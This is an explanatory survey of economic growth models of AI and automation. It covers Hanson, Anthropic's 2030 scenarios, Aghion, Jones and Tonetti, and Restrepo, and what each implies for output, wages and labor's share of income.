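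Zeira's model doesn't fit the historical record well. It implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have kept rising as automation continued after the Industrial Revolution, but Aghion and colleagues point out that both were roughly stable for most of the 20th century. One explanation, which they credit to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones. The fraction of tasks that machines do then stays constant, and so does growth.

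Zeira later adopted a similar solution in *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018), which adds a steady supply of new human tasks and concludes that unemployment from automation shrinks toward zero. Firms buy machines only if wages are high, and wages stay high only if new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones. Automation therefore displaces a shrinking fraction of workers. The result relies on assuming that labor's share of income never falls to zero, which is close to assuming that full automation can't happen.

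Hanson acknowledges that his fixed list of jobs ignores new kinds of work. New jobs would slow the shift of work to machines if people were better at them than computers, but machines would do any new job in which computers had the advantage from the start.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, uses a task model to compare possible paths for the US economy up to 2030. The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into instances, such as one review. As in Hanson's model, whichever of labor and capital is cheaper does the work. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so output depends more on the slowest tasks than in Hanson's model.

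The main difference is that the border doesn't follow from computer prices. Korinek and colleagues choose how far AI gets, how widely firms use it and how much it helps. To a first approximation, these choices determine the gain in productivity:

Gain = 0.6 × (share of human work that AI can affect) × (share of that work in which people use AI) × (gain per use)

In the substantial scenario, the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.6 is labor's share of income. The 0.45 is the gain per use, expressed as a logarithm, and is equivalent to 57% more output for the same cost. GDP rises by more than productivity because the economy also builds more capital.

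| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI's work without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
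| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of human work and people used it in a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, the 1.4% share rises to 4% in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one.

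The model can be solved exactly if displaced workers find new jobs immediately. This solution can be used to move from the modest scenario to the extreme one by changing one assumption at a time. The size of each step depends on the order in which the assumptions change, and the calculation leaves out AI's small effect on research.

| Assumption changed | Extra GDP in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 1.6% |
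| AI can affect 50% of human work | 4% |
| People use AI in 60% of that work | 13% |
| Each use raises productivity by 123% | 24% |
| AI does 90% of its work alone | 26% |
| No new human tasks appear | 43% |
| Workers take time to change occupations | 32.4% |

The lack of new tasks contributes the most, about 17 percentage points, followed by the larger gain per use (11) and wider use (9). New human tasks hold output back because they use labor, which the economy can't expand, for work that capital would otherwise do. People limit growth in the Solow model for the same reason. Slow job changes reduce the extreme scenario's potential gain by about a quarter, because nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030.

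The results also depend on the supply of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rent on capital. If it grew by only 1%, AI would add 21% to GDP in the extreme scenario instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. If capital were unlimited at a constant return, which is close to what Hanson assumes, wages would be 30% higher. Under the 3% assumption, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, and nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

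Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. When they put the answers into the model, the median result was 8.6% extra GDP, close to the result in the "substantial" scenario.

Press coverage has focused on the extreme scenario. Financial Express reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. The article notes that this isn't a prediction. It also says that AI performs almost all knowledge work in this scenario, whereas in the technical paper AI does a little under half of it.

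The 15.4% growth rate is about half the threshold for explosive growth, and it applies to the transition period. Much of that growth comes from AI spreading to more work, which has to stop at some point. The model also limits AI to cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, and leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

More importantly, the model leaves out most of the feedback from research. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work that people used to do, more than twice the 13% at which growth accelerates without limit in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. In this model, though, AI adds to research only by making the economy richer, and better technology doesn't improve AI in return. Technology in 2030 is only 0.6% more advanced than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues regard this effect as a likely lower bound. According to Anthropic's *What will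 our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the model, more than one outside economist who reviewed a draft also thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Other reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

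## Tasks that cannot replace one another

In Hanson's model, the elasticity of substitution between jobs (σ) is one, so enough machines in some jobs can always make up for too few workers in the others. When σ is below one, each task limits how much the economy can produce. Some models of AI still predict explosive growth in this case, but only after machines have taken over nearly all tasks.

### Automation and Baumol's cost disease

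Aghion and colleagues brought weak links into the study of AI by combining Zeira's model of automation with an observation by William Baumol. In 1967, Baumol noted that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones, including many services, grow. If farms double their output per worker, food gets cheaper, but people spend the savings on other things instead of eating twice as much. Growth then comes to depend on work that is essential but hard to improve.

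In their model, machines do a fraction b of all tasks and people do the rest. Firms spread capital evenly over the machine tasks and labor evenly over the human ones, which gives:

Y = A × (b^(1/σ) × K^ρ + (1 − b)^(1/σ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Automation raises capital's share of income because machines do more tasks, while more capital per worker lowers it because σ is below one. The following example uses σ = 0.5, with A and L fixed at 1.

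| | Tasks machines do | Capital | Output | Capital's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 | 2.67 | 33% | 1.78 |
| More capital | 50% | 4 | 3.20 | 20% | 2.56 |
| More capital and more automation | 59% | 4 | 3.89 | 33% | 2.59 |
| Sudden automation | 67% | 2 | 3.00 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Capital catches up | 67% | 3.2 | 4.00 | 56% | 1.78 |

Doubling the capital stock raises output by only 20% if machines keep doing the same tasks. If they also take over another 9% of tasks, output rises by 46% and capital's share returns to a third. This balance can last. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and nothing else improves, output per person eventually grows at a steady rate:

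g = (fraction of remaining tasks automated each year) / (1 − σ)

At σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2%. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, capital's share settles near one third even though the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero. Growth and capital's share can both stay stable while automation continues, unlike in Zeira's original model.

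But the model doesn't guarantee this balance. Aghion and colleagues say that economists don't know enough about how automation responds to research to predict whether it will grow faster or slower than capital. The last two rows of the table show what happens if it grows faster. Machines suddenly become able to do many more tasks, and firms use them until a machine costs as much as a worker, which happens when machines do two thirds of tasks. Output rises by 12.5%, but wages fall by 44%, as in the temporary collapse that Korinek and Suh describe.

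Wages recover once the economy has 60% more capital, which takes 16 years if the capital stock grows by 3% a year and five years if it grows by 10%. Automation also spreads existing capital across more tasks, so it raises output only when each automated task has more capital than each task done by people has labor.

### The gain from doing some tasks infinitely well

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop this approach furthest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start with an extreme case in which machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes. Suppose that these tasks account for a fraction s of all costs. In the formula for output, Y^ρ is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's fraction of the sum equals the task's cost share. Since ρ is negative when σ is below one, a task's term shrinks to zero as its output becomes infinite.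 Only the other tasks' terms remain:

(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ

Solving for the gain:

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Cost share | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited software would raise output by about 1% at σ = 0.3 and 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labor's income, or a third of all income in the economy. Doing all of that work infinitely well would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 (the paper gives 18%).

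Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) also reports a gain of 19%, taken from a later article by Jones in which cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs. The match is a coincidence, since with a cost share of 50% the formula gives 19% only if σ is 0.2. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

The formula also leaves out most of the benefit because it keeps the output of all other tasks fixed. If people who used to do cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, labor in those tasks would double, and the total gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. Once capital had grown in proportion to output, the economy would be 2.7 times its original size, which is still a limited gain. Retraining half the workforce would take a long time, so 19% is a better estimate of the immediate effect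 than of the final one.

Losing a weak link lowers total output much more than perfecting it raises output. At σ = 0.3, halving the output of a task with a 2% cost share lowers total output by 3.3%, and a 90% cut would halve it. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links therefore slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

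### Estimates of the elasticity between tasks

Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of the elasticity between capital and labor as a whole. Gechert and colleagues review many such studies and find an average of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ because they include two ways firms can respond when wages rise. Firms can use more machine-made inputs, which σ covers, and they can also move tasks from people to machines, which it does not.

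Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.3. The immediate gain in output from infinitely good cognitive work would be 5% if σ were 0.1 and 158% if it were 0.7. The evidence that σ is below one is much stronger than the evidence for any particular value.

Computers provide some of that evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent data. Their price therefore fell faster than their use grew, as one would expect if computing can't easily replace other inputs. These data can't show how easily machines will replace people in tasks that no machine could do at the time.

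Weak links also don't prevent machines from replacing people within a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine that can harvest grain is a perfect substitute for a farm worker in that task, but more harvesting can't make up for a lack of planting. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) therefore argues that σ stops mattering once human labor is no longer one of the weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's model too, growth accelerates even at σ = 0.3 if machines do every task, because more machines then increase the output of all tasks together.

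### How much past growth came from automation

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much automation contributed to growth in the past. They use US government data on output, labor, capital and income shares for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for four other industries from 1987 to 2017. "Productivity" here means total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by increases in labor and capital.

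The list of tasks in their model is fixed, but methods change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Each task has its own level of human productivity and machine productivity, and a firm switches to machines when they become the cheaper option. As at the border in Hanson's model of jobs, the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people:

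Productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' lead)

Machines' lead is how much machines improve at their tasks each year minus how much people improve at theirs. The baseline combines people's improvement with gains from general causes, such as better management of the whole economy.

To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti start from labor-augmenting productivity, which is output per hour adjusted for changes in labor's share of income. It grew by 2.3% a year. Some of this growth occurred because automation concentrated workers on fewer tasks, which by itself adds the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. That rate, the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, averaged 1.7%. The baseline is then at most:

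2.3% − 1.7%/0.7 = −0.1%

People and general causes together therefore contributed almost nothing. Productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so machines' lead must have been at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

This step needs an assumption about which tasks firms automate. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use at least as much labor, on average, as the other tasks people still do. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. People need many hours for work they are bad at, so automating it replaces a lot of labor. If firms instead automated tasks that used little labor, the baseline could be higher and machines' lead smaller.

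Jones and Tonetti then estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks since 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Machine tasks would have become ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42%, so fast progress on those tasks would have contributed little to growth.

| Industry | Productivity growth | Automation rate | Machines' lead | Machines' lead if the automation rate is halved | Growth lost without new automation |
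|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50% |

The figures for machines' lead and lost growth are lower bounds. The loss is greatest for private business partly because the calculation stops automation there in 1950, but in 1987 for every other industry except agriculture. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly without new tasks, although companies would then have had less reason to develop the machines.

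### ChatGPT's estimates of automation

The data don't directly measure how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry. Each task had to exist throughout the period and be one that people could do in principle. ChatGPT then estimated how far firms had automated each task at different dates. For private business, the average estimate rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

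The historical finding depends heavily on these numbers. Halving the automation rate would raise the baseline from −0.1% to 1.1% a year, which is almost all of productivity growth, and cut machines' lead from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti don't report the lost growth in this case, but their formula implies that with a lead of 0.1 points and a capital share of at most 42%, the guaranteed loss would be less than 4% of growth instead of 87%.

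An error of this size is possible. Starting from 33% in 1950, halving the automation rate would mean machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. Researchers could easily disagree by that much about what counts as a task and when a machine does it. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, but repetition would not reveal a bias that all the answers share.

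The value of σ matters less for the general conclusion. At σ = 0.1, private business would have lost at least 57% of its productivity growth. At σ = 0.5, it would have lost 134%, so productivity would have fallen.

### Simulations of future growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces new ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, the economy grows, and it spends more on research. The returns to research, r, are one third, and people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% by judgment.

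They simulate two futures. In one, machines continue to improve at the rate they have in private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Each future has three variants: machines eventually do every task, people always do 3% of tasks, or people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

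| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Long run, machines do all tasks | accelerates without limit | output becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Long run, people's share shrinks toward zero | approaches 19% | output becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Long run, people always do 3% of tasks | falls to a low rate | falls to a low rate |

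If improvement continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Even full automation takes about two centuries to produce infinite output, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February on an earlier version of their work. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually depends on how fast they improve at those tasks, because everything else has become plentiful.

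In the variant where people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, a single number determines what happens in the long run. Φ (phi, not the learning rate in Hanson's model) is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when total output grows by 1% and research spending grows with it:

Φ = r × (0.5 + 0.57 × θ)

θ is the percentage by which machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. The 0.5 is the same percentage for people, and 0.57 is the long-run ratio of capital's income to labor's. In the private business simulation, θ is 4.13 and Φ is 0.95. In the computer simulation, θ is 9.96 and Φ is 2.06. If Φ is below one, growth settles at:

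g = Φ × (population growth) / (1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1% and Φ at 0.95, this gives 19% a year. If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit.

The private business simulation is so close to the threshold that small changes in the inputs greatly change long-run growth. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ from the automation rate and σ. If nothing else changed, a σ of 0.5 would raise Φ to about 1.3, and growth would accelerate without limit. A σ of 0.1 would lower it to about 0.8, and growth would settle near 4%. Growth over the next few decades is less sensitive to the inputs because the economy moves very slowly toward its long-run path when Φ is near one.

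The computer simulation begins with 4.2% growth and passes 6% by 2030. US output per hour was still growing by about 2% a year in 2026, so machines across the economy have not yet improved as fast as computers. If they start to do so later, the simulation's dates would also move later.

Growth is somewhat faster in newer results. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed growth rising to 3.0% if past trends continue and to 13.0% under "Moore's Law Everywhere", a successor to the computer simulation. Bayesian Investor dates the 13% to 2040 and reports a σ of 0.2 for the newer version. Lowering σ alone would slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti probably also changed other inputs.

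### Why the paths look alike for decades

In the private business simulation, growth is nearly the same in all three variants for 75 years, although one ends in infinite output and another in near-stagnation. This is because the variants differ only in the last few tasks, and machines have to take over many others first.

Machines do 81% of tasks today by ChatGPT's estimate, which leaves 19% for people. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would take 109 years to fall to 3%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 44 years. The automation rate rises over time in the simulations, so the variants' results diverge somewhat sooner.

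All three variants fit the historical record equally well, so it can't show which one is correct. For the same reason, several more decades of moderate growth would not rule out an explosion later. Which variant is correct depends on whether machines will ever do work such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Jones and Tonetti include these among their examples of tasks that people may keep for decades.

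### Whether past automation is a guide to AI

The main objection to these simulations is that they estimate the effect of AI from machines that weren't AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) writes that the model contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Coey was responding to the January version, which predicted that output in 2040 would be only 4% above its old trend. Jones and Tonetti added the computer simulation in March. It addresses part of the criticism by letting machines improve much faster than in the past, but Coey's more specific suggestions still apply.

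In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey expects companies to direct research at the weak links, where the rewards are greatest. Jones agrees in the May slides that weak links earn high returns. But companies had the same incentive in the past, and growth stayed near 2%. The past automation rate already reflects whatever effort they made to automate their most expensive work, so Coey's objection holds only if AI makes such targeting easier than it was.

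Coey also points out that the model treats all ideas alike, so in it AI can't improve itself faster than it improves tractors. The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues separates AI from other technology, but its 13% threshold assumes an elasticity of one.

AI could also change how research works by helping scientists find and combine earlier discoveries. In the private business simulation, a rise in r from 0.33 to just above 0.35 would push Φ past one and turn steady growth into acceleration without limit, but r would have to rise much more to matter by 2050.

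Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a separate input that the economy can build. In the model, capital can already do any task in which it is cheaper than labor, so digital workers would change little if they were just another name for capital. They would matter if they could do tasks that the model reserves for people, or if companies could increase their number much faster than the stock of other machines.

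Finally, Coey suggests that people and machines may do the weak-link tasks together. A better machine would then also make the person more productive, and the task would hold back the economy less. Jones and Tonetti exclude this by definition. They ask how much better a college graduate without a computer is at inverting matrices today than in 1950, and they count all the gains from better tools as gains in the tasks that machines do. This is reasonable when a calculator takes over the arithmetic entirely, but less so when a doctor discusses a diagnosis with an AI system.

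Bayesian Investor accepts the model but rejects its inputs, because the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many different tasks. Bayesian Investor expects that around 2030 robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as people, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Things like energy, rather than human labor, would then limit growth.

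In this forecast, people's share of tasks falls from 19% to 1% in ten years. Machines would have to take over about 29% of the remaining tasks each year, seven times the historical rate in the computer industry. General-purpose robots could do that in principle, because companies wouldn't have to invent a new machine for each task. But the evidence of rapid progress comes mainly from cognitive work, and Bayesian Investor only predicts that it will extend to physical tasks.

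Jones bases the case for slower change on history. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet. In the May slides, Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from falling, and that AI could be the next such invention. Self-driving cars also show how long the last tasks can take, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after a robot car race in 2005. This record is good evidence against explosive growth from a technology that automates some tasks, but weaker evidence about one that could do nearly all of them, because none of the earlier inventions could.

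A few tasks that only people can do might also hold back living standards without holding back the production of robots and computers. Bayesian Investor argues that jobs such as dementia care could stay with people without slowing the expansion of industry. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can replace labor in making more machines but not in making consumer goods, so the number of machines can grow rapidly. If the production of consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas with a capital share of 0.4, and the capital stock grows by 50% a year, consumption grows by 20% a year. If σ is below one in consumer goods, labor limits consumption, and people benefit little from the extra machines.

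### Signs of a singularity in economic data

If machines were overcoming the weak links, one sign should be that computers' share of income rises as computing gets cheaper, because firms would use computing in place of other inputs. So far the share has fallen, but the data are from 2024 and miss most of the recent spending on AI data centers.

Wages are another sign. Trammell and Korinek report that William Nordhaus, after his 2015 study of the economic prospects for a singularity, noted that wages would rise rapidly along with output if machines became close but imperfect substitutes for people. US data don't show this either, since productivity is growing at its usual pace and labor's share of income has fallen.

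Capital's share of income has risen, as expected, from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data. But the share is an unreliable sign of accelerating growth, since market power can also raise it. It also might not reveal a real acceleration. In their simulation, when people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero, capital's share settles near 36% even as output heads toward infinity.

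## Work that stays with people

Some work may stay with people even if machines can do it, because customers want a person or because automation would cost more than it saves. Hanson considers the first possibility in a variation on the basic model, in which buyers keep spending a fixed fraction of output on human services. Service from a person may carry a status that a machine imitation lacks.

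### Hanson's human-only services

In Hanson's example, human labor's output share falls from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Machines gain the other 0.20, which raises the computer share to 0.22. The growth formula from the basic model then gives:

g = (1% + 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.22 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.22) = 8.7% / 0.28 = 31%

Output doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months if machines do everything. Growth stays above 30% only if the human share ends up below about 0.055.

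The effect on wages is much larger. A wage now equals 5% of output divided by the number of people, so it grows as fast as output per person, almost 30% a year. In the basic model, wages fall by 35% a year because machines can do any job.

Wages still fall at first. When machine workers become profitable, only a fifth of people work in human-only services. The others compete with machines, and wages fall as fast as computer prices until everyone has moved into human-only services. With Hanson's numbers, this takes about two years, and wages halve before they start to rise.

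| Human share that remains | Growth | Doubling time | Lowest wage compared with the start | Years until wages recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 21% | 39 months | 67% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 27 months | 49% | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 42% | 20 months | 24% | 8 |
| 0 | 45% | 18 months | falls toward zero | never |

These figures assume a constant interest rate and workers who can change jobs immediately, so a real recovery would take longer. But even with a human share of 0.01, which hardly slows growth, wages would eventually stop falling and start to rise.

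This depends on what buyers do as human services become expensive. At a share of 0.05, an hour of human work costs about 19 times as much after a decade of 31% growth, while machine versions of the same service get cheaper. Hanson assumes that people keep spending the same fraction of output on the human version.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion about labor's share. The model has two premises. The economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. The amount of work done in each task is:

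X = L + Q/c

L is human labor, Q is the compute used for the task, and c is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labor. This amount may be enormous for some tasks, but it is always finite.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Likely examples are growing food, producing energy, science and national defense. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

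A task can be a bottleneck in this sense without being a weak link. At any finite elasticity of substitution, including the Cobb-Douglas case, an extra hour in a task that stays fixed becomes ever more valuable as everything else grows, so every task is a bottleneck. A task is supplementary only if the value of another hour of it has a ceiling, however rich the economy becomes. If nobody would ever pay more than $500 for an extra hour of live music, live music is supplementary.

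Machines eventually take over every bottleneck task. If people kept one, their number would limit how much of it got done, so the value of an extra hour of their work would rise without limit. Replacing that hour takes a fixed amount of compute, and compute doesn't become more valuable as it becomes more plentiful. At some point the hour is worth more than the compute, and firms automate the task. An hour of work on a supplementary task may never be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, in which case people keep doing the task.

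This is consistent with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, even though the theory seems to imply that people and machines should each specialize in what they do relatively best. Ricardo's theory allows a large country to make both goods when it trades with a small one, and here the machines are like the large country. Compute grows and the workforce doesn't, so full specialization would produce ever more of the machines' goods and a fixed amount of everything else.

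### Output as a sum of compute and labor

A small example shows how this changes the production function. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of two equally important tasks, and there are 100 workers. Replacing a worker takes one unit of compute in the first task and four in the second. As long as only people do the second task and only machines do the first, compute and labor multiply:

Y = Q^½ × 100^½

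Once machines do both tasks, a worker in the second task is worth exactly the four units of compute that he or she saves. The 100 workers are equivalent to 400 units of compute, and the two inputs add up:

Y = ¼ × (Q + 400)

When the economy divides compute evenly between the tasks, one more unit of compute adds ¼ to output. The wage is therefore ¼ × 4, or 1, and stays there.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labor's share | Output if only people can do task two | Wage | Labor's share |
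|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 500 | 1 | 20% | 400 | 2 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 1% | 2,000 | 10 | 50% |

Restrepo proves that output becomes a sum like this for any production function with constant returns to scale. Supplementary work adds one more term to the sum, and that term has an upper limit. People who do supplementary work earn less than the compute that could replace them would cost, because firms would otherwise automate it. They can have steady jobs, but their wages can't keep rising.

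The title refers to how little production then depends on people. In the last row of the table, output would fall by 0.5% if half of the workers left. If people alone could do the second task, the same loss of workers would reduce output by 29%.

Labor's share can't exceed the fraction of all computing power, human and artificial, that human brains provide. Restrepo puts a brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second in one place and 10^15 to 10^18 in another, and the world's computers in 2023 at 10^21. By the wider range, eight billion brains have 8,000 to 8 million times the computers' capacity. If computing capacity doubled every seven months, the recent rate for AI computing, it would match all human brains 8 to 13 years after 2023. Labor's share could then be at most 50%, and about four years later at most 1%.

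### Who gains from the transition

Total wages never fall below what they would be without AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. In a competitive economy, they would already have moved if that raised total output, so they must be producing at least as much where they are. In the example, 100 workers without any compute would earn 0.5 each, half of what they earn after full automation.

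In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that this compares full automation with none. Today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose from automating the rest. In one such case in the table, the economy has 40,000 units of compute when someone discovers how to automate the second task. Output then rises fivefold and wages fall from 10 to 1.

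Restrepo's model allows for such a fall in wages. If a lack of compute delays automation, wages adjust smoothly and total wages rise throughout. If a lack of algorithms delays it, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and workers' wages drop when machines take over the last task that needed their skills. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit automation in some tasks and AI's abilities to limit it in others. They also cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the most expert parts of a job.

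The guarantee also depends on labor and compute being the only scarce inputs. If land and energy are scarce too, workers in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for them. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and land rents would still rise, which helps people who own land more than those who rent it.

### The cost of replacing a person

Hanson and Restrepo disagree about labor's share because they make different assumptions about the replacement cost c. In Restrepo's model, c is finite for all work, but in Hanson's variation it is infinite for some services because buyers don't want a machine's version. Hanson's result also requires that buyers be willing to pay ever more for an hour of human service as they get richer, which makes these services bottlenecks in Restrepo's sense.

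Bara (2025) confirms this in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* by changing only the replacement cost. If at least one essential physical task has an infinite replacement cost and output is Cobb-Douglas, labor's share settles at the exponent on physical work instead of falling to zero, so Restrepo's equations yield Hanson's constant human share.

If some work takes a very large but finite amount of compute to automate, that only delays the decline in labor's share. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute grows by 22% a year. Labor's share falls to 50% after 11.5 years, stays there for about 80 years and then declines again. Bara's table lists it as zero in year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives 17%.

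The dates depend on rough inputs. Bara's economy has half a million workers, and its yearly supply of compute is roughly what the world's AI chips can do in one second. With three billion workers and a full year of those chips' computing, machines would start to take over physical work after about 50 years instead of 92. If compute doubled every seven months, it would take about eight years. Robots would also have to be available, which Bara's example doesn't model.

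Restrepo argues that a finite amount of compute could do even work that seems to need a person. Enough compute could provide a therapist who matches the best in the world, is always available and knows the patient perfectly. Few parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because it came from a machine. This argument is persuasive where people mainly want a result, such as recovery from an illness. It is less persuasive for sports, where Thompson and colleagues say that spectators pay partly to see humans struggle.

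In conference slides with nearly the same title as the paper, Restrepo accepts that all the value in arts and sports may come from watching people perform. But arts and sports compete with entertainment made by AI, and he finds it hard to see something valued for cultural reasons as a bottleneck. Even if everyone considered some art form infinitely valuable, it would support rising wages only for a few performers. Hanson's formula gives an average wage and doesn't show how many people share in it.

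### Where people may prefer people

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, lists eight reasons why employers or customers might still want people after AGI. Four are temporary:

- Companies need time to build and adopt the machines.
- Some jobs depend on unwritten knowledge, such as how to restore an antique clock.
- Customers may not trust machines. Doctors and lawyers could become a "human veneer" who pass on an AI's advice.
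- Laws require judges, lawmakers and company officers to be natural persons.

The other four may last longer. Patients and parents may value authentic human connection in therapy and childcare. Sports fans and theater audiences want to identify with a fellow human. Many religions reserve certain acts for people. People may also have to remain the final judges of whether AI systems act according to human values.

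Korinek expects even some of these to weaken, because as machines improve, a customer who insists on a person gives up more and more quality. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek considers it unlikely that labor's share of income will stay near its present level.

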